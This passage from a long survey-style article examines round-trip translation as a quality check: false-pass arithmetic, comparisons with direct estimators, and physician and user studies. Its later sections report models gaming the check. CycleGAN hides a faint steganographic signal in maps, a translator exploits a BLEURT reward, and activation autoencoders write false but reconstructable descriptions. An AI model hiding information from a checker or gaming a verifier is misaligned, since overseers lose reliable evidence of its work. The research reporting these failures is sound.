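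They then used a set of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on medical cases. For 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, they compared the model's consistency with how often it reproduced those mistakes. More consistent models reproduced more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on ordinary medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

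The result holds when comparing one model with another, but within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause trouble, so the comparison rests on only ten models. The link also became much weaker when the researchers removed one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to judge that reasoning. Some models may say yes too readily, which would make them look consistent and also lead them to overlook omissions. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency, and they do not claim that consistency causes mistakes.

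Still, it is a reason not to choose a model for its self-consistency. It also fits what Min and colleagues found with faulty programs.

### Using a different model for the return step

Using a different model for the return translation should expose any private conventions of the first model that the second does not share. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) compares round trips through one system and through two for Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy. Its three translation systems had similar scores on ordinary tests between Ladin and Italian. The researchers translated 10,000 sentences into the other language and back, and round-trip scores were worse when a different system did the return translation than when the same system did both.

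This would be expected if each system handled its own phrasing better than another's. The three were about equally good, so a weaker return system is not an obvious explanation for the drop. But a lower score does not mean fewer false passes. The second system may have exposed errors that the first would have hidden, or it may have mistranslated good translations with unfamiliar wording. Nobody had marked which translations were wrong, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The training data also included these sentences, which raised all the scores.

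*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studies how models favour themselves when they write translation tests and judge the results. The bias was stronger in languages the models handle poorly, where their output followed narrow, repetitive patterns specific to each model. A model would probably translate its own text of this kind back more easily than another model would. If so, using the same model in both directions inflates scores most in low-resource languages, and a second model might matter most there. M-GATE and LiT both rely on a single model for these languages.

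Oksanen's experiment comes closer to measuring the effect on false passes, because it gave the same wrong translations to two versions of a return model. The version trained on the manufacturer's manuals hid more than four times as large a share of the errors as the other version. Neither version had produced the translations, so the experiment did not compare using the translator itself as the return model with using a different model. It does show that a return model independent of the translator can still hide many errors if it can predict the likely content of the source.

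A sensible choice is therefore a return model that did not produce the translation and has not seen the source or many documents like it. It should expose more private conventions and restore standard wording less often.

### What changes as models improve

Text in the wrong language should become rarer as models learn more languages, and a language-identification program can catch most of what remains, except when the languages are closely related. Idioms translated word for word should also become rarer. But using a better model to translate back won't necessarily expose the ones that remain, because it is more likely to recognise the English idiom behind them.

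Better models should also make fewer mistakes in gender and formality, but the remaining ones will pass the round-trip check as easily as before, because a return step that works correctly still hides them.

Repair and stable conventions are likely to become more common as models get larger. A model that knows more about the world and has read more documents can reconstruct more from a damaged text, although Skorobogat and colleagues believe that careful attention to instructions may offset this. In the probability experiment, consistency increased with model size, with an average error of 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 4.6 for the full-size GPT-5. Larger models may also follow human usage more closely, in which case more of their conventions will be correct.

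The false-pass rate can rise while translation gets better. Suppose an older model gets 100 of 1,000 translations wrong, and 20% of the wrong ones pass the round-trip check. A newer model gets only 50 wrong, but 40% of them pass. Someone who reads only the translations that fail would find 80 errors from the older model and 30 from the newer one, but would miss 20 from each.

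## From ranking systems to trusting one output

A check can rank translation systems correctly and still give little reason to trust any single translation. Suppose three systems get 5%, 20% and 50% of their outputs wrong. As in the earlier calculation with 1,000 outputs, a round-trip check passes 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones.

| System | Outputs that are wrong | Outputs that pass | Wrong among passes |
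|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 65% | 31% |

The pass rates rank the systems correctly and have a perfect linear correlation with the true error rates. But nearly a third of the outputs from C that pass are wrong.

### Why a good ranking says little about false passes

If *e* is again the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of right outputs that pass and *b* the false-pass rate, then

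pass rate = *a* − *e*(*a* − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for every system, the pass rate falls steadily as errors increase, however small the gap between *a* and *b*. Suppose 85% of wrong outputs passed instead of 40%. The three systems would then pass 89.75%, 89% and 87.5% of the time, so the check would still rank them correctly. But 49% of C's passing outputs would be wrong, compared with 50% of all its outputs, so the check would have almost no value for judging a single output.

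Testing more outputs makes the ranking more certain. At the original rates, a test of 100 outputs per system would put A and B in the wrong order about 7% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would almost never do so. But a larger test doesn't make a single translation from C more trustworthy, because 31% of C's translations that pass the check are wrong however many outputs the researchers test.

The ranking fails if the round-trip test misses some systems' errors more often than others'. If 80% of B's wrong outputs passed, its pass rate would be 88%, slightly higher than A's. Somers's literal translation programs benefited in this way. A high correlation between round-trip scores and quality is therefore evidence that the test detects different systems' errors at about the same rate, but that rate could be low.

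You can't calculate the error rate from the pass rate either, unless you know *a* and *b*. Consider a system that passes 80% of the time. If the check passes 85% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, about 7% of the system's outputs are wrong, including fewer than 1% of those that pass. If the check passes 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, 60% of the outputs are wrong, including more than half of those that pass.

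### Compared with models that read both texts

The main alternative to a round trip is a direct quality estimator, a model like COMET-QE that takes both the source and the translation as input. Agrawal, Salehi and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on single sentences in *Quality Estimation via Backtranslation at the WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Task*. Moon and colleagues had found only weak correlations for round trips at that level. Agrawal, Salehi and colleagues used the neural system mBART50 to translate Czech outputs back into English, then compared the results with the sources using three similarity functions.

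| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Round trip with BLEU | 0.14 |
| Round trip with chrF | 0.18 |
| Round trip with BERTScore | 0.33 |
| Organisers' direct estimator | 0.56 |

They then multiplied the BERTScore by the score from a version of COMET, a direct estimator, so a translation had to score well on both to do well. The next table gives rank correlations with human ratings for three translation directions.

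| Direction | Round trip | COMET | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.285 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| English to Russian | 0.210 | 0.383 | 0.390 |
| Chinese to English | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.257 |

Combining them helped each time, but hardly at all for Czech and Russian. Zhuo and colleagues found gains of about the same size. For Chinese to English, the round trip was slightly better than COMET on its own, though both were poor.

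The gain probably comes from very bad translations. Among Czech outputs that people rated more than one standard deviation below average, round-trip scores correlated with the ratings at 0.23 and COMET at 0.14. Among those rated at least one standard deviation above average, the correlations were 0.02 for round-trip scores and 0.14 for COMET. Round-trip scores were therefore almost useless for telling a good translation from a slightly better one. A certificate has to work on good translations, because they will be most of the outputs that pass.

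Some terrible translations still scored well. One source sentence described a singer returning to music "at the age of 22". Both the Czech translation and the returned English had "in the year 22", but the two English sentences still got a BERTScore of 0.949. A person comparing them could have caught this error. Another Czech output began with the untranslated English word "Promulgate", which came back unchanged and helped the sentence score 0.959. A person who saw only the English would have seen no sign of this error.

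A related method avoids writing out a back-translation. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a translation model to compute how probable the output is as a translation of the source. The researchers also tried the reverse, computing how probable the source is as a translation of the output, which is how likely a return model would be to reproduce the source exactly. The reverse probability gave no advantage over the forward one, which alone ranked systems about as well as BLEU, a metric that needs references. They did not evaluate scores for single sentences.

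That paper also suggests that judging a translation can be easier than producing one. The scoring model ranked better systems well, even though its own translations were middling or worse by BLEU in most of the languages tested. This answers the objection to direct estimators that a model able to recognise the best translation should be able to write it.

### How good the direct estimators are

Direct estimators are not good enough to certify single outputs either. In 2025, WMT tested 48 automatic raters, some with references and some without, on translations in 16 language pairs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that raters built on large language models ranked systems best. On single segments, they did worse than YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three older measures that compare the output with a reference.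 The organisers call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. They had chosen texts hard to translate, and people rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems differed most, so the result may not hold for easier material.

Even the test on single segments measured only how often a rater correctly ranked different systems' translations of the same segment. A rater could do this perfectly without knowing whether the best translation was correct.

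The organisers and other research teams also wrote tests of the raters' weaknesses. The raters could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and their scores agreed poorly with human ratings for low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues most want round trips to replace direct judges for those languages. The single-sentence comparisons above cover Czech, Russian and Chinese, so they do not settle whether round trips are the better choice for low-resource languages.

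In 2026 WMT added a task that comes much closer to certification. Entrants must say whether each translation is free of errors, without using a reference. The aim is to find segments that can be used "without further human intervention" (WMT, 2026). A segment counts as error-free if human raters marked no errors in it and gave it at least 85 out of 100. One baseline applies a cut-off to COMET scores, and another labels every segment as faulty.

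WMT's organisers chose the Matthews correlation as the main measure because error-free and faulty segments are unlikely to be equally common. It is a sensible way to compare entrants on the same outputs, but it doesn't show how far to trust a pass. In the three-system example, the check's Matthews correlation would be higher on C's outputs (0.52) than on A's (0.33), although 31% of C's passes are wrong, compared with 2.3% of A's. Someone deciding whether to publish a translation unread needs to know what share of passes are error-free, which WMT plans to report as a secondary measure.

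Consistency tests on other tasks depend on the starting error rate in the same way. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before a question and measured how much a model's answers changed. For example, they put a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Like a round trip, this test uses a model's consistency to judge an answer without a reference.

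Across 16 models, the probability that a right answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one was 0.92 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.60 for school statistics. Guessing would give 0.5, and the check in the three-system example would score 0.75. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the probability was 0.82, but the models got most of the questions wrong, so even the most consistent answers included many errors. Averaged over all possible cut-offs for the consistency score, only about 39% of the answers a user would have accepted were right, compared with 94% on the arithmetic problems.

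### What people do with a back-translation

These correlations come from automatic comparisons. In ordinary use, a person reads the back-translation, can notice a phrase like "in the year 22", and may know which mistakes matter. Three studies tested how well people judge translations this way, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian. Each saw a request in English, such as a question to a hotel, and typed it in their own words while a program translated it. They could reword the English until they were satisfied, then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. The program also randomly showed a back-translation, highlighted English words that had probably caused errors, suggested paraphrases, or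 did some combination of these. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations from 2,486 completed forms.

Seeing a back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points. The translations scored between 4.19 and 4.26 out of 5 with a back-translation and between 4.12 and 4.17 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the forms, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14.

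The earlier drafts suggest why the rewording achieved so little. Zouhar and colleagues compared earlier drafts with final versions in the roughly three in ten forms that had a usable earlier draft. When people had only a back-translation, the final Czech or Estonian matched what they had typed 0.33 points better than the earlier version did, but what they had typed had moved 0.24 points away from the original request. Measured against that request, the translation improved by 0.10 points, which was not significant. People seem to have adjusted their message until it translated well, making it less faithful to the request. The raters may have exaggerated that loss by marking down harmless rewording.

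Some changes to the English wording improved the Czech translation. "I teach my son English" had been translated as teaching a son who is an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" corrected it. But changing "if my ID has expired" to "if my ID is out of date" turned a good Czech sentence into an ungrammatical one about the card becoming obsolete.

The added confidence may have been justified, since most of the translations were good and people's average confidence was below the average quality rating. The experiment also gave them little chance to show they could spot a bad translation, because it scored their final text and not a decision to accept or reject it.

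### Physicians and discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each of 28 translations to a patient who read only Chinese. The physicians saw sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw Google's back-translations, and 30 saw a label, based on COMET's score, indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Three bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and nine a moderate or greater risk to the patient.

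The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A physician who was always right with full confidence would score 100, and confident mistakes lowered the score more than hesitant ones. The direct estimator's labels raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

The results for the dangerous sentences were very different. The paper lists a sample of seven sentences, six of which carried at least a moderate risk. The table shows how many physicians correctly withheld those six.

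| Subject of the sentence | Risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

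Averaged over these six, 13% of the physicians who saw a back-translation would have handed over a harmful translation, compared with 54% of those who saw a label. These are false-pass rates for people, though for only six sentences. Much of the difference came from the labels, because the translations of both high-risk sentences were labeled as keeping most of the meaning, and many physicians evidently believed this.

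Back-translation did worse overall because physicians using it scored lower on adequate sentences than those with the labels, though they scored higher on inadequate ones. A clumsy back-translation can make a good Chinese sentence look doubtful, so a careful physician either withholds the sentence or approves it without much confidence. Physicians also rated their confidence in using back-translation at work lower, at 1.6 out of 5 compared with 2.6 for the labels.

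Back-translation was arguably the better aid here despite its lower score, because withholding a good translation takes an interpreter's time, while handing over a harmful one can injure a patient. But physicians could still approve harmful translations. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found that 8% of Google's Chinese translations of such sentences could cause significant harm. If physicians reading back-translations approved 13% of those and 80% of the rest, 1.4% of the sentences they approved would be harmful. If errors were independent, about one in four sets of instructions with 20 approved sentences would contain at least one harmful sentence.

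### Choosing between kinds of help

The third study, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), compared back-translation with three other aids. Its participants were 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They read 20 sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, which the researchers had made by planting errors, some trivial and some serious, in good human translations. Bilingual annotators judged half the translations safe to share and half unsafe. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to send to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first unaided and then with one of the aids.

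| Help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The question table showed answers from the English source next to answers from the back-translation. All the aids except highlighting made people significantly more accurate than they had been unaided. The difference between the question table and back-translation was not statistically significant.

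People given back-translations were the least likely to change a right decision to a wrong one. Those given written assessments were the most likely to, although participants rated the two equally helpful. People can abandon a correct judgement because an assessment contradicts it, whereas with a back-translation they have to weigh the evidence themselves. Even so, people using back-translations were wrong 28% of the time, and they did significantly worse on bad translations, which are the ones a certification check most needs to catch.

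### Why the studies differ

Zouhar and colleagues found no improvement in translation quality, while the two later studies found that people often made better decisions. These results are compatible because back-translation can help someone notice a bad translation without helping them write a better one. A person who knows no Czech can only guess which English wording will produce a good Czech translation. The people filling in forms in Zouhar and colleagues' study also started with mostly good translations, so there was little to improve, whereas about half the translations in the two later studies were bad.

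With back-translation, the physicians were better at judging bad translations, and the COVID-19 participants were better at judging good ones. The kind of error may explain this. Google's worst medical translations were garbled; the epilepsy diagnosis, for example, became something like "seizure of seizure" in Chinese. Garbled text tends to look odd when translated back. Ki and colleagues had changed a word or phrase in an otherwise excellent translation, which would come back as fluent English with one detail different. The physicians may also have done better on bad translations because they know which details in a discharge note are dangerous.

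How the help is presented also matters. A direct estimator improved the physicians' scores when it gave them a plain sentence about the whole translation, but highlighting parts of the Spanish did little for people who could not read it. Highlighting words in the English source hadn't helped in the web-form experiment either. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for high-stakes use, since one was better at recognising safe sentences and the other at catching dangerous ones. They did not test the combination on physicians.

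### Asking both texts the same questions

The question table in the COVID-19 study comes from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a method designed for people who cannot read the translation. One language model lists the facts in the source, and another program discards any that do not follow from the source. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. Differing answers suggest a translation error.

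Suppose an English instruction says to take a capsule four times a day for seven days, but the round trip returns "seven weeks". A measure of overall similarity might still score the pair highly because most of the words match. The question "How long should the patient take the capsules?" gets the answer "seven days" from the original and "seven weeks" from the returned text, which shows the reader the one important difference. AskQE can therefore catch errors in the returned text that a similarity function or a hurried reader misses.

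Ki and colleagues' method cannot catch an error hidden by the return step, because its second set of answers comes from the same back-translation. If *hän* has returned as "he", the question "Is the doctor a man or a woman?" gets the same answer twice. Ki and colleagues assume that a good return system is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones, which would make the method report too many errors. Oksanen's experiment with machinery manuals shows that this assumption can be badly wrong when the return model can draw on knowledge of the type of document. Ki and colleagues also tried answering the questions from the foreign text itself, which would avoid the problem, but this was worse at separating serious errors from trivial ones.

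AskQE distinguished well between minor and serious planted errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the two sets of answers was 0.82 when the translation contained only spelling mistakes and 0.50 when a word or phrase had a different meaning. It had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Natural errors in biomedical translations were much harder to distinguish. The average overlap was 0.74 for translations with at most negligible errors and 0.69 for those with critical ones.

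The researchers then simulated a user who accepts or rejects each biomedical translation based on its score. The correct decision was to accept translations with no major or critical error and reject the rest.

| Basis for the decision | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, comparing answers by shared words | 75.8% |
| AskQE, rejecting only above five mismatched answers | 74.2% |
| Round trip with BERTScore | 68.9% |
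| AskQE, comparing answers by embeddings | 63.8% |
| xCOMET, a direct estimator | 63.8% |
| MetricX, a direct estimator | 59.6% |

Both kinds of round trip scored higher than the direct estimators, but the best version of AskQE did little better than a rule that must have accepted nearly every translation. That rule rejected a translation only if it had more than five mismatches, and AskQE asked an average of only 3.4 questions per translation. The rule was still right 74.2% of the time, so most of the translations were evidently acceptable. The other methods probably scored lower because their cut-offs rejected too many good translations. Ki and colleagues set those cut-offs by splitting each method's scores into two clusters, which need not correspond to good and bad translations.

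The results also show that a higher correlation or average score doesn't guarantee better decisions. The embedding version of AskQE had the highest correlation with human ratings of any method in the comparison, at 0.27, but made worse decisions than a plain round trip. Similarly, claimcheck had a higher average score than a direct judge on formal statements in Lean, but also a higher false-pass rate.

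The question table was more useful in the study with human participants than this simulation would suggest. One participant said they went back to the translated phrase whenever the colours showed that two answers differed. The questions drew people's attention to differences, and people could decide for themselves whether those differences mattered.

### Testing the order of the segments

AskQE needs a return translator and someone who can read the source. Neither exists for an animal's calls or an undeciphered language. Paradise and colleagues designed the shuffle test, described earlier, for this situation. It needs only the translator's output, which must be in a language that people and language models can read.

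Suppose a translator turns three consecutive whale calls into "The calf is hungry", "It swims to its mother" and "It has fed and is resting". A language model would rate this order as more plausible than most of the other five possible orders. The translator must work on each call separately, because if it saw all three at once, it could make up a coherent story without understanding any of them.

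One passage is weak evidence, but testing more passages gives stronger evidence. If the translations are meaningless, a language model choosing between the true order and one shuffled order will be right half the time. Over 20 passages, it would pick the true order 15 or more times by chance only about 2% of the time.

The shuffle test catches failures that a round trip cannot. For example, a system could assign an arbitrary English sentence to every call and translate back by looking up the pair in a list. Like a cipher, it would pass every round trip, but it would fail the shuffle test because consecutive calls would produce unrelated sentences.

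The test can't assess translations of texts whose parts make equal sense in any order. Even a perfect translation of a price list would do no better than chance. The test also judges the translator over many segments rather than on any one. If nine sentences in a story are right and the tenth gives the wrong number of fish, the true order will still look best.

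## What happens when models are trained to pass the check

Developers can also use round trips to train a model. They score the model's round trips on ordinary text, adjust the model to raise the score, and repeat. This is attractive for languages with few human translations, because the training text needs no references. But the model may get better at recovering the source without getting better at translating it.

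### Two translators that teach each other

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained two systems together, one from English to French and one from French to English. The first system translates an English sentence *x* into French, giving *y*. A language model that knows only French rates how natural *y* is, and the second system calculates how probable *x* is as a translation of *y*. The reward combines the two:

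reward = *α* · log P(*y*) + (1 − *α*) · log P(*x* | *y*)

Training then adjusts both systems to increase the reward, and the process repeats starting from a French sentence. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn the highest rewards.

The French language model discourages copying because it would give an English sentence a very low probability. But Xia and colleagues set *α* to 0.005, which gave this term little weight. Both systems had already learned from human translations, and this probably did more to keep their output faithful. Human translations made up half the training text at first, and the researchers phased them out gradually.

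The table gives BLEU scores on news text. The standard systems learned only from human translations, either all 12 million sentence pairs or a tenth of them.

| Training | English to French, against references | French to English, against references | Round trip from English | Round trip from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, a tenth of the pairs | 25.32 | 22.27 | 28.28 | 32.63 |
| Dual learning, a tenth of the pairs | 28.73 | 27.50 | 48.94 | 50.38 |
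| Standard, all pairs | 29.92 | 27.49 | 39.92 | 45.05 |
| Dual learning, all pairs | 32.06 | 29.78 | 51.84 | 54.65 |

The translations improved by between 2.1 and 5.2 points against references, while round-trip scores rose by between 9.6 and 20.7 points. Round-trip scores could rise more without anything being wrong, because both steps had improved and the two kinds of score use different texts. But in the middle two rows, judged by references, dual learning on a tenth of the pairs was 1.2 points worse into French than standard training on all of them, and no better into English. Its round trips from English still scored 9 points higher, so anyone choosing between the two by that score would have picked the worse translator into French.

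Part of the rise may have come from more literal translation. Before dual learning, the system translated "the majority of the growth" as *la plus grande partie de la croissance*, which came back as "most of the growth". Afterwards it wrote *la majorité de la croissance*, which came back as "the majority of growth". Both French versions are good, but the second is closer to the English wording. The same sentence mentions natural gas "schemes". After dual learning, the system translated this as *régimes*, a word that suits pension schemes but not gas projects. The word came back as "systems", so the mistake is hard to spot from the English alone.

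Dual learning soon became one part of larger systems, including the Chinese-to-English news translator in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018).

### Learning without human translations

In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample and colleagues trained a translation model on separate collections of text in each language, with no human translations. Round trips alone could not have been enough, by the relabelling argument. Their method starts from a crude word-for-word translator, using a word list that a program had derived from the same texts.

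Training then combines the round trip with two other tasks. In one, the translator repairs sentences that have some words missing and others out of order, which teaches it what normal sentences in each language look like. In the other, a second network learns to identify a sentence's language from the translator's internal representation, and the translator learns to prevent this. Sentences with similar meanings in the two languages should then get similar representations.

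*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) also combines translating back with repairing damaged sentences. Its system translated poorly, scoring 15.56 BLEU from French to English and 10.21 from German to English. Dual learning with a tenth of the human translations scored 27.50 on French-to-English news from the same competition, although the scoring details may differ. Still, a system that consistently gave most French words the wrong meanings would have scored far below 15, so the extra constraints evidently substituted in part for human translations.

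### The hidden signal in the maps

The clearest case of a network learning to pass the check in an unintended way comes from image translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another did the reverse. Training rewarded realistic pictures and round trips that ended close to the original image.

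One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, as expected, but the photograph reconstructed from the map had the dots in the right places. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph tested.

The return network saw only the map, so the information had to be there. Chu and colleagues looked for it by amplifying the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Areas that had seemed blank turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map did not show under the same treatment. They also added random noise *z* to the maps and measured how much the returned photographs changed:

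*V* = average of ‖ *g*( *f*(*x*) + *z* ) − *g*( *f*(*x*) ) ‖

Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as far stronger noise did when added to the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm. This suggests that the return network took most of its information from the fine pattern rather than from the visible streets and buildings.

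The maps still looked plausible because the part of the training that judged them checked only whether they resembled real maps, and the pattern was too faint to spoil the resemblance. But training also required a close round trip, and a correct map does not hold enough information for one. It does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many photographs fit the same map. A network that drew ordinary maps would have been penalised for every such detail that was wrong in the reconstructed photograph.

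The return network also adapted as training went on, so that ever fainter patterns were enough to make it produce a particular photograph. Chu and colleagues could start from almost any map, add a pattern too faint to notice, and get back a photograph of their choice. A perfect round trip through such a network is no evidence that the visible map is right.

They suggested giving the map an extra channel for the leftover detail, like the extra files in DELEGATE-52, so the network would not need to hide it.

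Text has less room than an image for an invisible signal, but a correct translation can lose information in the same way. "Can you help me?" does not show whether the German original used *Sie* or *du*. A pair of systems trained on round trips might learn to mark the difference with an extra comma, which an English reader would ignore but the return step would decode.

A model can also pass the check in cruder ways, such as the copying that Allamanis and colleagues thought training on their score could cause. An editing model could leave the document unchanged, or make the edit and append a copy of the original for use in the return step. A person who looked at the forward output would notice either trick immediately.

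### Round-trip rewards for low-resource languages

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) applied the idea to NLLB, a family of models that translate between about 200 languages. The training used 6,000 English sentences and six other languages: Central Aymara, Friulian, Wolof, Dyula, Bhojpuri and Russian. The model makes several attempts at translating each sentence out of English and back, and training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average. The reward is chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

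The table gives chrF++ scores for translation out of English, measured against human references and averaged across the six languages.

| Further training | 600 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| Round trips, learning to reproduce the source word by word | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Round trips with reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary back-translated training data | 36.2 | 38.4 |

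Reinforcement learning raised the scores for every language on both models, by 0.5 to 5.1 points. This is good evidence that a round-trip reward can improve the forward step. Training on ordinary back-translated data produced about the same gain, but it requires text in the other language, while the round-trip method requires only English. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the subject matter, because the training and test sentences came from the same collection. The test also used the same measure as the reward. The COMET score for Russian, the only one of the six languages with a reliable version of COMET, rose as well, from 0.84 to 0.86.

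As a precaution, Attia and Fikri penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. They updated that copy every 16 steps, so the penalty probably limited how fast the model changed more than how far. They also had separate language models rate the forward translations after training, in case these had turned into nonsense that the return step could still decode. The ratings improved for five languages and fell very slightly for Bhojpuri.

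The choice of similarity function made a large difference. Rewarding chrF++ alone raised forward scores by an average of 2.5 points in the settings compared, and rewarding BLEU alone raised them by 1.6. When the reward was BLEURT, a neural network trained on examples to rate how well two sentences match, round-trip scores on Central Aymara rose while the quality of the forward translations collapsed. The model had found English sentences that scored highly on BLEURT for reasons other than their similarity to the originals.

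Moon and colleagues found neural comparisons much better than word overlap for ranking finished systems. Training can reverse that advantage, because a model trained to score well on a learned measure will exploit flaws that ordinary translations never trigger. The collapse happened with one small model and one language, so it doesn't show that every neural measure would fail this way.

The published examples suggest that training corrected omissions and repetitions. Asked to translate "Sounds great to me, I'm so excited! What is the horse's name?" into Russian, the original model translated only the question. Translating a sentence about rheumatic illnesses into Wolof, it repeated one phrase over and over. Both errors ruin a round trip, so the reward discourages them. After training, the Russian translation included both sentences, although it still asked about "horses" in the plural.

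A reward of this kind does not increase when the model corrects an error that the return step hides. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and 40 of those pass. Suppose training removes 45 of the 60 errors that the check caught and none of the 40 that it missed. Now 55 outputs are wrong and 40 of them pass, so the false-pass rate has risen from 40% to 73%. If 90% of right outputs still pass, the share of passes that are wrong falls only from 4.7% to 4.5%, even though the translator makes 45% fewer errors.

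### Turning a model's internal state into text

Researchers studying the internal states of language models have looked most closely at whether a trained round trip produces true text. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The activation is the source and the description is the forward output. No reference description exists, so the training rewards close reconstruction.

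Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model. The rebuilt activation was specific enough to identify the original among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But where the original text had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the method rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it is faithful.

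Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method independently at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In early experiments, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained the networks on Claude's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, and added a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language.

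To look for a hidden code, the researchers altered the finished descriptions and measured reconstruction again, much as Chu and colleagues had added noise to the maps. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French caused only small losses, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a paraphrase of "Sarah gives away marbles" still mentions Sarah and marbles whether or not the claim is true.

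The descriptions contained many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the reward should favour true claims somewhat. However, the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

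Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the connection more directly. They trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B from Claude's normal summaries and another from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

| Starting summaries | Reconstruction at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
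|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Both reconstructed activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and what a description includes about the last word matters most for reconstruction. Another is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If descriptions reliably replace apples with marbles, the second network can learn to read "marbles" as apples, as in the colour swap.

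In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added an irrelevant sentence, calling for the destruction of Carthage, to every starting summary. By contrast, training removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying information about the activation. The reward thus favors informative text, which can include false statements.

### Changing the reward

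Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported claims increased and the writing got worse as reconstruction improved during training on three open models. Reconstruction correlated with a combined index of these faults at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the rate of false claims stayed flat for Claude. Differences between the models or the judges could explain the discrepancy.

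Lek and colleagues also identified information that the usual reward ignores. The second network has to commit to one guess, and the reward depends on its squared distance from the true activation. If all activations have length 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

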